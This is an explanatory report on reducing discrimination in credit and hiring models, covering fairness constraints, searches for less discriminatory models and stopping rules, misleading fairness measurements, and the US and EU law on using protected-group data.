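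Post-processing doesn't reliably harm a model's predictions less than building a fairness condition into training. Narla adjusted the cut-offs of three models that predicted who would pass the bar exam. The gap shrank by 96% or more for each, but one model lost 1 point of accuracy and the others about 15. Part of that loss came from choosing the new cut-offs to optimize a different measure of accuracy, rather than from narrowing the gap. In the same study, a loan model had predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. The adjustment brought the ratio close to 1, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the true rate.

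### Whether fairness in training lasts

The training algorithm enforces the limit only on the training records. If those include few people from group B, a model can meet the limit by fitting the quirks of those few, and the gap reopens with new applicants. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in neural networks trained on records of criminal defendants. The gap between men and women was wider on new data than in training, especially when there were few training examples. With some fairness penalties, this discrepancy was twice as large as with ordinary training.

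They also prove an upper bound on the average discrepancy, which grows in proportion to:

1 / (n(A) + 2) + 1 / (n(B) + 2)

where n is the number of people from each group. With 500 from each, this comes to 0.0040. With 900 from A and 100 from B, it is 0.0109, so the same total number of records gives a bound 2.7 times as loose if nothing else changes. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) likewise finds that fairness carries over only if no group is too small and the model isn't fitted too closely to its training data.

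When Kliachkin and colleagues set limits for five marital-status groups in Virginia, a model trained with a fixed penalty met all of them in training but broke the one for divorced people on new data. The models whose training adjusted to the limits didn't break that limit. Post-processing can fail too. Narla's adjustment widened one model's gap between male and female students from 24 points to 36, because it chose the cut-offs on records that the model had almost memorised. With cut-offs chosen on separate records, the gap fell below 1 point. Any rule on training should therefore require developers to measure the gap on people whose records they didn't use to train or adjust the model.

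### What a regulator should require

A regulator could require lenders to use a named technique, which an examiner could check by reading the training code. But given the results of Simson and colleagues, any technique the regulator picked would suit some lenders badly. Using the technique also wouldn't guarantee a smaller gap, since the lender in the example could apply a penalty of 0.2 and keep its whole 30-point gap. In three of Narla's four cases where the model started with a gap under 5 points, post-processing made the gap worse.

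*Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence* (Tommasi, Bucci and colleagues, 2021) proposes that certification should limit both the gap and the loss of accuracy, and require records of how the system behaves over time. An examiner can check the numbers without knowing how the developer trained the model, and developers can use any training method that works. But fixed limits may be impossible to meet together. If the lender in the example had to keep its gap within 10 points and lose no more than 4 points of accuracy, no model would comply, so the rule has to specify which limit to relax. It should also set a minimum approval rate for good borrowers in the disadvantaged group, or lenders may comply by refusing more people.

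A rule could require a **documented attempt**, in which the developer trains models under several limits, records each model's gap and error on new data, and explains its choice. This is the most flexible requirement and the hardest to check. Many methods have little effect on a given dataset, so a lender could try one unsuitable method and truthfully report that fairness training didn't help. The examiner would have to rerun some of the training or insist on several methods.

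Requiring a result is the best default, because the result is easy to check and lenders can choose how to achieve it. A lender that can't achieve it could then submit a record of its attempt, so examiners wouldn't have to review how every lender trains its models.

### Would firms invest less in accuracy?

So far the firm has been trying to build the most accurate model it can. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, argue that improving accuracy costs money and that a fairness constraint can reduce the return on that spending. In their model, a lender chooses how much effort to put into telling good borrowers from bad ones, and the same effort separates them better in group A than in group B. The paper compares a single cut-off for everyone with *equal opportunity*, which requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group.

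Suppose the lender makes an effort of 0.4. In group A, good borrowers' scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 and bad borrowers' from 0 to 0.6. In group B, where effort is half as effective, the ranges are 0.2 to 1 and 0 to 0.8. A cut-off of 0.6 approves 67% of good borrowers in A and 50% in B. To approve 67% of good borrowers in B too, the lender must lower B's cut-off to 0.47 and accept more people who default. Further effort now earns the lender less, so it makes less effort. Its model becomes less accurate and approves fewer good borrowers in both groups.

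Whether B ends up better or worse off depends on how risky its applicants are. In the table, this risk is what the lender would lose on all of B's bad applicants divided by what it would earn on all the good ones. The table uses the paper's cost function, with costs set so that a lender with a single cut-off chooses an effort of 0.4.

| Rule | Loss divided by profit | Effort | Good borrowers approved, A | Good borrowers approved, B |
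|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | Either | 0.40 | 67% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 1.05 | 0.36 | 57% | 57% |
| Equal opportunity | 1.15 | 0.30 | 43% | 43% |

In the last row, the rule harms the group it was meant to protect. Fu and colleagues find that effort also falls if lenders compete, if the number of approvals affects how well lenders can judge later applicants, or if the rule encourages more people in B to become good borrowers. They support their assumption that B is harder to predict with 3,776 loan applications on the crowdfunding site Prosper, where their best algorithm made correct predictions for 73% of men and 65% of women.

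The researchers who proposed equal opportunity in 2016 had argued the opposite, that a lender has a reason to build a better model if it bears the cost of its uncertainty about group B. This can hardly happen in the model of Fu and colleagues, because the lender can make only one kind of effort, which always works better for A. A real lender could buy data that helps it judge B's applicants in particular, such as rent payments, and equal opportunity would make such data more valuable. Fu and colleagues recommend making the two groups equally predictable. They also assume that the lender isn't prejudiced, though they acknowledge that prejudice is the main reason for anti-discrimination law.

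### Would applicants' qualifications suffer?

*Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) studies an institution that pays a penalty for the gap in selection rates. A penalty that is too small changes nothing, as with the multiplier of 0.2 in the lending example. A large enough penalty proportional to the gap can close it completely, but one proportional to the square of the gap can't, because the saving from narrowing the gap further shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

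They then let people's qualifications change after each decision. Without a penalty, the groups become equal over time, but with one, the gap can persist or grow. In their example, 60% of A and 40% of B are qualified at first, and selecting people who are slightly underqualified makes them less likely to improve. A weak penalty has no effect, so the gap still fades. A strong one keeps selection rates equal throughout. A penalty in between leads the institution to select these underqualified people, and the gap ends up wider than it began. This happened in 7 of 20 simulations that started from real law students' grades and used random patterns of change.

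The groups become equal without a penalty only because the model assumes that qualifications change by the same rule in both. If group B has worse schools or less family wealth, it may not catch up on its own, so a penalty would have no progress to interrupt. Montaseri and Gohari also assume that the institution knows everyone's qualifications and ignores the future. They prove that if qualifications change gradually, and selection makes people more likely to improve and less likely to decline, the groups are equal in the only stable state, whatever the penalty. The result therefore depends on whether a loan helps a borrower who barely qualifies. Repaying it builds a credit record, but defaulting damages that record.

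Both models constrain who gets selected, so a limit on a bank's final approvals would affect its investment and its applicants in the same way as a fairness condition built into training. Neither is therefore an argument for regulating decisions instead of AI models.

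## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also reduce a disparity without changing its training algorithm. It trains many models, discards those that predict too poorly, and uses the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups. This is possible because many models can have similar accuracy but treat individuals or groups differently, which is called *model multiplicity*.

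Suppose 50 people apply from each group, and 30 in each group would repay. Two models each refuse 10 people who would repay and approve 10 who would default, so both are 80% accurate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, A | 0 | 5 |
| Good borrowers refused, B | 10 | 5 |
| Defaulters approved, A | 10 | 5 |
| Defaulters approved, B | 0 | 5 |
| Approved, A | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
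| Approved, B | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The first model approves 80% of A and 40% of B, while the second approves 60% of each. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either and might never notice the difference.

The models can differ this much only because they make so many mistakes. If they made two mistakes per 100 applicants, moving those mistakes around could change the gap by at most four points. Models that predict default or job performance usually make far more. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, add that every extra performance requirement rules out more alternatives. A firm could therefore define good performance so narrowly that only its own model qualifies. The researchers want firms to be required to justify their definition.

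### Who should have to search

In the last step of a US disparate impact case, the plaintiff usually has to propose a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues want the firm to look for one first. They argue that a model isn't "necessary" if the firm could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Since such a model almost always exists, a firm that never searched can't show that its own was necessary. The firm is also much better placed to search than the plaintiff, because it has the data and already compares many models to find the most accurate.

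There is some precedent for requiring firms to search for alternatives. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer claiming business necessity had to show there was no acceptable alternative. The 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests also made a reasonable search for alternatives part of the employer's justification. But in 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the plaintiff's task, and in 1991 Congress put that burden on plaintiffs in employment cases. Black and colleagues think the firm's own burden can still include a search, though they concede, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell, that this reading isn't yet widely accepted. In credit, the consumer finance regulator used to call for such searches, but its 2026 rule removed the effects test on which they depended.

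In 2013, the US housing department justified leaving the burden on plaintiffs on the practical ground that neither side should have to prove a negative. A duty to search mostly avoids that problem, because the firm has to prove only what it tried. The argument is weaker when it moves from showing that an alternative exists to claiming that it matters, since Black and colleagues acknowledge that a search may not find a large reduction in disparity. Multiplicity is therefore a good reason to require firms to search, but not to presume that every firm with a disparity could have avoided it.

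### How a search works

A lender could search as follows:

1. Set a tolerance, which is how much worse than the original an alternative may predict and still count as equally good.
2. Generate candidates. The cheapest way is to retrain with a different *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The lender can also resample the training data, drop inputs, or tune settings such as the depth of a decision tree.
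3. Discard candidates outside the tolerance.
4. Measure the gap for each remaining candidate on *held-out data*, meaning records of people whom the lender didn't use in training.
5. Choose the candidate with the smallest gap, and measure it again on a further set of people.
6. Document every candidate's results, the reason for stopping, and the reason for rejecting any model with a smaller gap.

The lender can also change what the model predicts. Black and colleagues cite research on US tax audits in which models had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was any fraud, a change that needed no new data.

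The main dispute in the best-known real search was over how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones, then looked for alternatives by trying different combinations of inputs and settings. It counted an alternative as good enough if its performance fell within the margin of error around the original model's measured performance. Several alternatives with smaller disparities did, but Upstart said that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models".

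Upstart had a point about the method, because the less data a lender has, the more accuracy it would have to risk. If a lender measures a model's accuracy as 80% on 2,000 people, the margin of error is about 1.75 points either way, so an alternative that scores 78.3% would count as equally good. With 200,000 people, the margin shrinks to less than 0.2 points. It makes more sense to set the tolerance by what lost accuracy costs the business, and to use the margin of error only to check that the test is large enough.

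The monitor took almost two years, and Upstart replaced its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. Black and colleagues argue that Upstart would probably have found one faster and more cheaply itself. Upstart's head of public policy says in National Mortgage News' *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that the company found a different change that made its model fairer without making it less accurate.

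For simple models, a lender can replace trial and error with an exact search. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is high enough. The method finds the linear model with the smallest gap, or shows that none meets the lender's requirements. In the method's basic form, an alternative cannot refuse more good borrowers or approve more defaulters than the original. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, which would let a lender swap one kind of mistake for the other.

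In 18 audits on three datasets, the method found a less discriminatory model every time. In 14 of them, it also proved that no linear model could do better on the audit data. In one audit of credit records, the original model refused good borrowers with short credit files 13.9 percentage points more often than other good borrowers. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points.

The improvement carried over to new people in 15 of the 18 audits, but some of the results look too good. On a German credit dataset, one original model refused 36% of good borrowers and the alternative refused none. That audit used only 200 people and 56 inputs, so the search probably fitted the quirks of that sample.

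### When to stop

A lender that retrains a complex model can always train another, so it needs a rule for stopping. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that it should stop when:

expected cut in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

Here c is the cost of training one more model, and b is the value of cutting the gap by one percentage point. If training a model costs $500 and cutting the gap by one point is worth $50,000, the threshold is 500/50,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

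The expected cut in the gap is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. Suppose the lender somehow knows that retraining produces gaps spread evenly between 6 and 14 points. If its best model so far has a gap of u, the next one has a (u − 6)/8 chance of beating it, and when it does, the gap shrinks by (u − 6)/2 points on average. The expected cut is therefore (u − 6)²/16 points.

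If the smallest gap found so far is 10 points, trying one more model would cut it by 1 point on average. That cut is worth $50,000, so the lender should pay $500 for another model. At 7 points, the expected cut is 0.06 points, worth about $3,100. At 6.4 points, it is 0.01 point, worth the same $500 that another model costs, so the lender should stop. One model in 20 has a gap of 6.4 points or less, so the search would take 20 models and cost $10,000 on average.

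The result depends heavily on the value of b:

| Value of cutting the gap by one point | Threshold | Stop when the best gap reaches | Models needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 point | 10 points | 2 |
| $5,000 | 0.1 point | 7.3 points | 6 |
| $50,000 | 0.01 point | 6.4 points | 20 |

A lender that cares little about the disparity can set b low and stop after two models while fully complying with the rule. Hays and colleagues leave the choice of b open, but they point out that an outsider can use the point where a firm stopped searching to estimate the most it could have valued a smaller disparity. That estimate would help a court, but a regulator that wants similar lenders to search equally hard should set b itself.

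### What the certificate guarantees

Real lenders don't know in advance how the gaps of future models will be spread. Hays and colleagues therefore replace both parts of the expected cut with upper limits. Without further assumptions, the most a new model could improve on the best one is the whole remaining gap. The chance that it improves at all is at most:

1 − (1 + (t − 1)/δ)^(−1/(t − 1))

where t is the number of models trained so far and δ is the accepted risk of error, such as 5%. The lender multiplies the two limits and stops when the result falls below its threshold. It can then give a court or regulator a certificate that, with 95% confidence, one more model would have reduced the gap by no more than the threshold on average. The guarantee holds even if the lender checks its results after every model and decides each time whether to continue.

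The certificate applies only to additional models trained with the same procedure on the same data. It doesn't show that the lender found the least discriminatory model, or that different inputs wouldn't have helped. A lender can widen the certificate's scope by having the training procedure choose at random among several types of model.

The certificate is also very expensive at the example's threshold. This table assumes that the best gap found is 6 points and each model costs $500.

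| Models trained | Upper limit on the chance of improvement | Upper limit on the expected cut | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.44 points | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.06 points | $500,000 |
| 7,100 | 0.17% | 0.01 points | $3.55 million |

Eliminating the remaining 6 points would be worth only $300,000, so no sensible lender would spend $3.55 million to certify that it had searched enough. Cheaper training doesn't solve this, because it also lowers the threshold. At $5 per model, certification would take about a million models and cost $5 million.

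The lender needs fewer models under stronger assumptions. If better models are at least as rare as worse ones, which is plausible, the limit on the expected cut halves and the number of models needed falls to about 3,300. Hays and colleagues also tried using the models already trained to estimate the possible improvement, but this made the limits slightly worse in their tests. A regulator could instead accept a certificate for a higher threshold. Certifying an expected cut below half a point takes 87 models and costs $43,500, though half a point would still be worth $25,000 to this lender. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop than for proving afterwards that stopping was right.

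The guarantee needs one more assumption because lenders measure gaps on limited data. The smallest measured gap is often partly due to luck, so that model's true gap tends to be larger. Hays and colleagues assume that this effect doesn't shrink as the search continues. When they gave their method the true gaps, it almost never failed. With measured gaps, it should have failed in at most 5% of searches, but on employment data it failed in 16% to 38%, depending on the type of model. It never failed on mortgage data with ordinary training. They attribute the failures to the artificial setup of their test. That may be right, but a court cannot tell whether a particular lender's data satisfy the assumption.

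### How much retraining achieves

Hays and colleagues tested their method on US census records used to predict income, employment records from Alabama, and mortgage applications from New York. They drew samples of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models of each type on each sample, and measured the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

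| Type of model | Income | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.5) | 30.0 (2.1) |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3) | 3.2 (1.4) | 19.2 (5.2) |
| Gradient boosted trees | 10.9 (1.3) | 6.3 (1.3) | 19.4 (1.3) |

Logistic regression is a linear model that predicts a probability, while boosted trees and random forests combine many decision trees. The highest and lowest gaps were often about 20 points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. But those are the extremes among thousands of retrained models, most of which had gaps much closer to the average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the smallest gap among 60 models will be about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. For boosted trees on the mortgage data, that is a reduction of 3 points, which would still leave a gap of over 16 points. For random forests it is 12 points, but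 the random forest with the smallest gap of all was about 5 points less accurate.

In every test, each model after about the 60th reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several tests, the gains were already tiny after fewer than 10 models. A lender that only changes the random seed or resamples its data can therefore get most of the benefit in an afternoon.

These numbers may overstate how much a search would help banks. Many banks train models on hundreds of thousands of records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less from one another. Searching may work better when combined with a fairness constraint during training. With a loose constraint, the average gap for logistic regression on the mortgage data fell from 30 points to 24, and the standard deviation rose from about 2 points to 6, so a search had a wider range of models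 to choose from.

### Models that only look fair

The smallest gap measured in a search can be much smaller than that model's true gap. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all approve 40% of group A and 30% of group B in the long run. It tests each one on a different sample of 500 people from each group. Chance moves each measured gap by about 3 points, so the smallest of the 100 will be about 2.5 points on average, even though every model has a true gap of 10 points. Testing all the models on the same people reduces this effect, because chance then shifts their measured gaps in similar ways, but doesn't eliminate it.

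Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, named the problem after *p-hacking*, in which researchers rerun an analysis until they get a significant result. They used mortgage records from Boston to train four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women, and split the records into training and test data in ten different ways. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 points, about twice as large as any of the others. But on one of the ten splits, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that split could present logistic regression as the type of model with the smallest gap.

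The choice of test applicants matters here too. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models in Suffolk County and then applied them to a more rural area near Boston, the gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 points to 30.6. The model with the smallest gap in Suffolk County no longer had the smallest there. A larger test sample from Suffolk County wouldn't have revealed these changes.

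They recommend that firms test fairness as carefully as accuracy, by repeating the measurement on several splits of the data and reporting margins of error. Firms should also record every test they run and commit in advance to how they will measure the gap. Retesting the chosen model on records not used to build or select it catches lucky results, but not changes in who applies.

A developer who searches honestly can also reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas trained 100 models on resampled data, chose the one with the smallest gap, and then compared all 100 on new people.

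| Data | Type of model | Change in the gap (points) | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Decision tree | −4.5 | 73% |
| Income | Logistic regression | −1.7 | 64% |
| Income | Random forest | −1.0 | 37% |
| German credit | Decision tree | −0.2 | 1.1% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | −1.4 | 1.8% |
| German credit | Random forest | −0.6 | 1.3% |

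On the income data, the search clearly reduced the gap, but with random forests it usually passed over a model that would have reduced it more. On the German data, which cover only 1,000 people, the search did little better than picking a model at random, which would succeed 1% of the time, and none of the reductions were statistically significant.

This matters for the law because some scholars have suggested punishing firms that considered a less discriminatory model and rejected it. If courts penalize a firm for rejecting a model that looks better only in hindsight, the firm's safest policy is not to search, or to keep no records. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should judge a firm's past conduct on the data it had before deployment, but should consider everything learned since then when deciding which model it should use from now on.

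Hindsight also makes it too easy to produce an alternative. With no limit on complexity, a plaintiff could propose a model that gives the right answer for everyone in the old data and approves everyone who applied later. The model would be perfectly accurate on the first dataset and show no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for lending. Laufer and colleagues conclude that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably expect it to work on new applicants, a question that no formula can settle.

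### What the sceptics get right

The most common objection is that a search could go on forever. In a 2022 post on a financial services blog, quoted by Hays and colleagues, Pace complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". The stopping rule provides such a limit for repeated retraining. Finding the least discriminatory model can still be impractical. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But they also show that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get very close.

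The rule doesn't answer the objection for the rest of the search, since a lender must still decide which inputs, targets and types of model to try. The lender could even choose a training procedure that produces nearly identical models, and then correctly conclude that more retraining is pointless. Black and colleagues would judge these choices by what research recommends and what competitors do. This standard is vague, but a regulator could make it more precise by publishing a short list of changes that every lender must try.

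Sceptics also worry about cost, on which the law has been inconsistent. In 2020 the US housing department stressed that firms need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative doesn't fail just because it costs somewhat more. The stopping rule can't determine how much a firm should spend, because the cost of training and the value of a smaller gap are inputs to it. Training is often cheap. Hays and colleagues estimate that they could have rented the computing power for all 4 million of their small models for $165. Staff time to review and approve a new model will usually cost a bank far more.

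If the alternative model predicts less accurately, someone also has to bear the consequences. The Philadelphia Fed reports that setting a fairness goal for lending in low- and moderate-income areas gives more creditworthy people there access to credit but also leads to more defaults. Better models reduce this tradeoff but don't eliminate it. Black and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the alternative to be equally accurate, which makes their duty easier to defend but limits how much it can achieve.

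Some firms might go further and claim that reducing disparity always makes a model less accurate. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only for extremely accurate models. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 700 from A and 500 from B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so the groups' approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. To close the gap, it could refuse 200 good borrowers from A, and would still approve 83% of all good borrowers and no defaulters. If the lender scores models by subtracting the percentage of defaulters approved from the percentage of good borrowers approved, this model scores 83, while an imperfect model that approves 90% of good borrowers and 10% of defaulters scores 80. An equally good model with no gap is therefore mathematically possible, though a lender might not be able to find one using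 the information on an application form.

The objection that the gains are small is the hardest to dismiss. Retraining alone often reduces the disparity by only a few percentage points, and the stopping rule can show that further gains would be small but can't make the earlier ones larger. The benefit to applicants may be even smaller if loan officers overrule the scores. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether differences between equally accurate models persist after human review. But a few points can affect many people. If a bank receives 100,000 applications a year from group B, raising the group's approval rate by 3 percentage points means 3,000 more loans.

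## Using protected data and staying within the law

A developer who wants to reduce a disparity needs to know which group each past applicant belonged to. But US law forbids treating people differently because of race or sex, and a developer who changes a model because of its effect on Black applicants has, in one sense, acted because of race. A lender therefore risks a disparate impact claim if it ignores a disparity and a disparate treatment claim if it tries to reduce one.

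### Four uses of group data

The risk depends on what the firm does with the data.

| Use | Example | Does an applicant's own group change her result? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Compare the groups' selection rates | No |
| Training | Penalise the gap while the model learns | No, but the groups' records shape the formula |
| Selecting | Choose the candidate model with the smallest gap | No, but the groups' results determine which formula she faces |
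| Deciding | Give each group its own cut-off | Yes |

Using group data to make decisions carries the most legal risk. In the running example, a cut-off of 80 approves 300 people from A and 200 from B. If scores are evenly spread within each band, lowering the cut-off for B to 74 would approve about 300 people there too. An applicant who scored 76 would then get a loan in B but not in A, which is disparate treatment on almost any reading. For hiring tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US employers therefore can't use the most common kind of post-processing.

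Comparing two groups' selection rates is hard to object to, because it doesn't change the outcome of anyone's application. Disparate impact cases start from that comparison, so a law that allowed the cases but forbade the comparison would make little sense. The difficulty comes when a firm that has measured a racial gap changes its model, because it can no longer do so in ignorance of race. Some banks therefore separate the staff who see group data from the staff who build models.

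Using protected data to train or select a model is more contested. The finished model never receives a new applicant's group, so two people with the same finances get the same score. But the make-up of the groups can still affect who gets a loan. To keep its gap under 15 points, the lender in the training example refused people with high incomes and short credit histories and approved worse risks instead, only because more of those worse risks were in group B. A refused applicant with a high income could fairly complain that she lost the loan because of the race of people with similar finances, whatever her own race.

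Choosing between equally accurate models doesn't require that sacrifice, but it still leaves some people worse off. In the earlier example of two such models, a lender that switched from the first to the second would make ten fewer loans to A, five of which would have been repaid.

### Does choosing a fairer model discriminate?

The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. In its view, the victims are the people who get "balanced down". The office doesn't discuss AI models, but its reasoning would cover the ten applicants from A.

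Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotions, saw that white firefighters had done better than the others, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Court held that throwing out the results was itself unlawful, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim.

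A developer has a good answer to *Ricci*. The city threw out results that firefighters had already earned on an exam, but nobody has earned anything from a model that a bank hasn't released. If the bank's random seed had happened to produce the second model first, no one in group A would think they had lost a loan. The Court drew the same line when it said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel doesn't address that passage. The answer is weaker for a bank that replaces a model already in use, although even then the people affected are future applicants who haven't been promised anything.

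The office's own reading of employment law also creates a problem for its position. The office accepts that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect can be evidence of intentional discrimination. But an employer that adopts the alternative in order to narrow the gap has acted to alter the racial balance. The opinion doesn't explain what an employer should do when a plaintiff offers such an alternative.

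A bank has no fixed number of loans to give out, so it can help one applicant without hurting another. Defenders of disparate impact rules for lending sometimes argue that the conflict therefore hardly arises there. But some ways of narrowing a gap do hurt applicants. The lender that tightened its limit from 30 points to 15 cut approvals in both groups.

Choosing among equally accurate models before release therefore seems the most defensible way to use group data. A constraint that makes the lender prefer riskier applicants is harder to defend, and separate cut-offs for each group are harder still.

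### What the EU requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates development directly. Its main duties cover *high-risk* systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. A firm that uses the system is a *deployer*, and a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

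Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, identifies three articles as the core of the Act's rules on discrimination by high-risk systems:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management system that runs throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. It must reduce those risks until what remains is acceptable.
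- **Article 10** requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.
- **Article 15** deals with systems that keep learning after release. The provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the inputs for later learning.

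If a bank's records include few borrowers from one part of town because of its past refusals, Article 10 requires the bank to look for this gap and address it. But the article sets no limit on a model's adverse impact ratio, so if a model trained on the repaired data still had a ratio of 0.67, that would not by itself violate it. Meding concludes that the Act mainly regulates a model's inputs, and that the EU's older non-discrimination law still governs its outputs.

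Under that older law, *indirect discrimination* resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the firm can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. *Direct discrimination* resembles disparate treatment, except that a claimant doesn't have to prove intent. A European bank therefore can't defend separate cut-offs for ethnic groups just by showing it meant well.

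Meding separates inputs from outputs a little too sharply, as his own account of Article 9 suggests. Providers must also document the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider that recorded a large gap between groups and did nothing about it would have trouble calling the remaining risk acceptable. But the Act doesn't define "acceptable" or "bias". Lawmakers left such details to technical standards, which are late.

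A software provider also may not know which cut-off an employer will use, and the cut-off can decide whether the model passes the four-fifths test. Article 27 partly addresses this by requiring some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system. The article names deployers that score people's creditworthiness as well as public bodies, although Meding reads it as covering only public bodies.

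### Sensitive data under the amended AI Act

European data protection law makes it hard to collect the information these tests need. It generally bars firms from processing *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a firm can test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules.

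The AI Act originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The lawmakers reasoned that bias can also come from the firm using a system, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as a risk score that keeps certain groups from getting a public permit, can do harm.

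The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the firm must meet six conditions:

- No other data would do the job, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the firm documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
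- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm's records explain why it needed these data and why others wouldn't do.

Article 4a clearly covers measuring bias. Because it also covers correcting bias, it should cover at least some uses of protected data in training models and choosing between them. It only permits processing data, so it doesn't authorise a bank to treat applicants from different ethnic groups differently. Outside the high-risk category, the lawmakers state that it creates no duty to look for bias.

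Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. The ban on access by other parties makes it hard for an employer to share applicants' ethnic origin with an independent auditor, or with the software company that built its model, even though the employer may need that company to fix it. The duty to delete the data protects applicants from leaks and misuse, but a bank that corrects its model in 2028 and deletes the data will have to collect them again if circumstances change in 2029. Deletion also limits what an examiner can reconstruct later, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues wanted firms to keep everything an examiner would need to rerun the training.

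The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Firms can therefore already use Article 4a, but the duties it was meant to support apply later. Articles 9, 10 and 15 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready.

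A firm that puts a high-risk system into service before the duties apply has to comply only if it significantly changes the system's design afterwards. A bank could release a credit model in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as it leaves the design alone. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities don't get this open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives private firms a reason to keep an old model when a fairer one is available. How much this matters will depend on whether regulators treat routine retraining as a significant change.

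### The US retreat from outcomes in lending

While the EU was making it easier to test for bias, US federal agencies were abandoning disparate impact, the rule that gave firms the most reason to test. The first change was to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the law that forbids lenders to discriminate. The new version, which took effect on 21 July 2026 according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate impact.

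The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which wrote the rule, relies on the wording of the Act. In the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the argument goes like this:

1. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact liability in laws whose text refers to the effects of an action. Employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and housing law covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home.
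2. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and contains no phrase about effects.
3. So it forbids only intentional discrimination.

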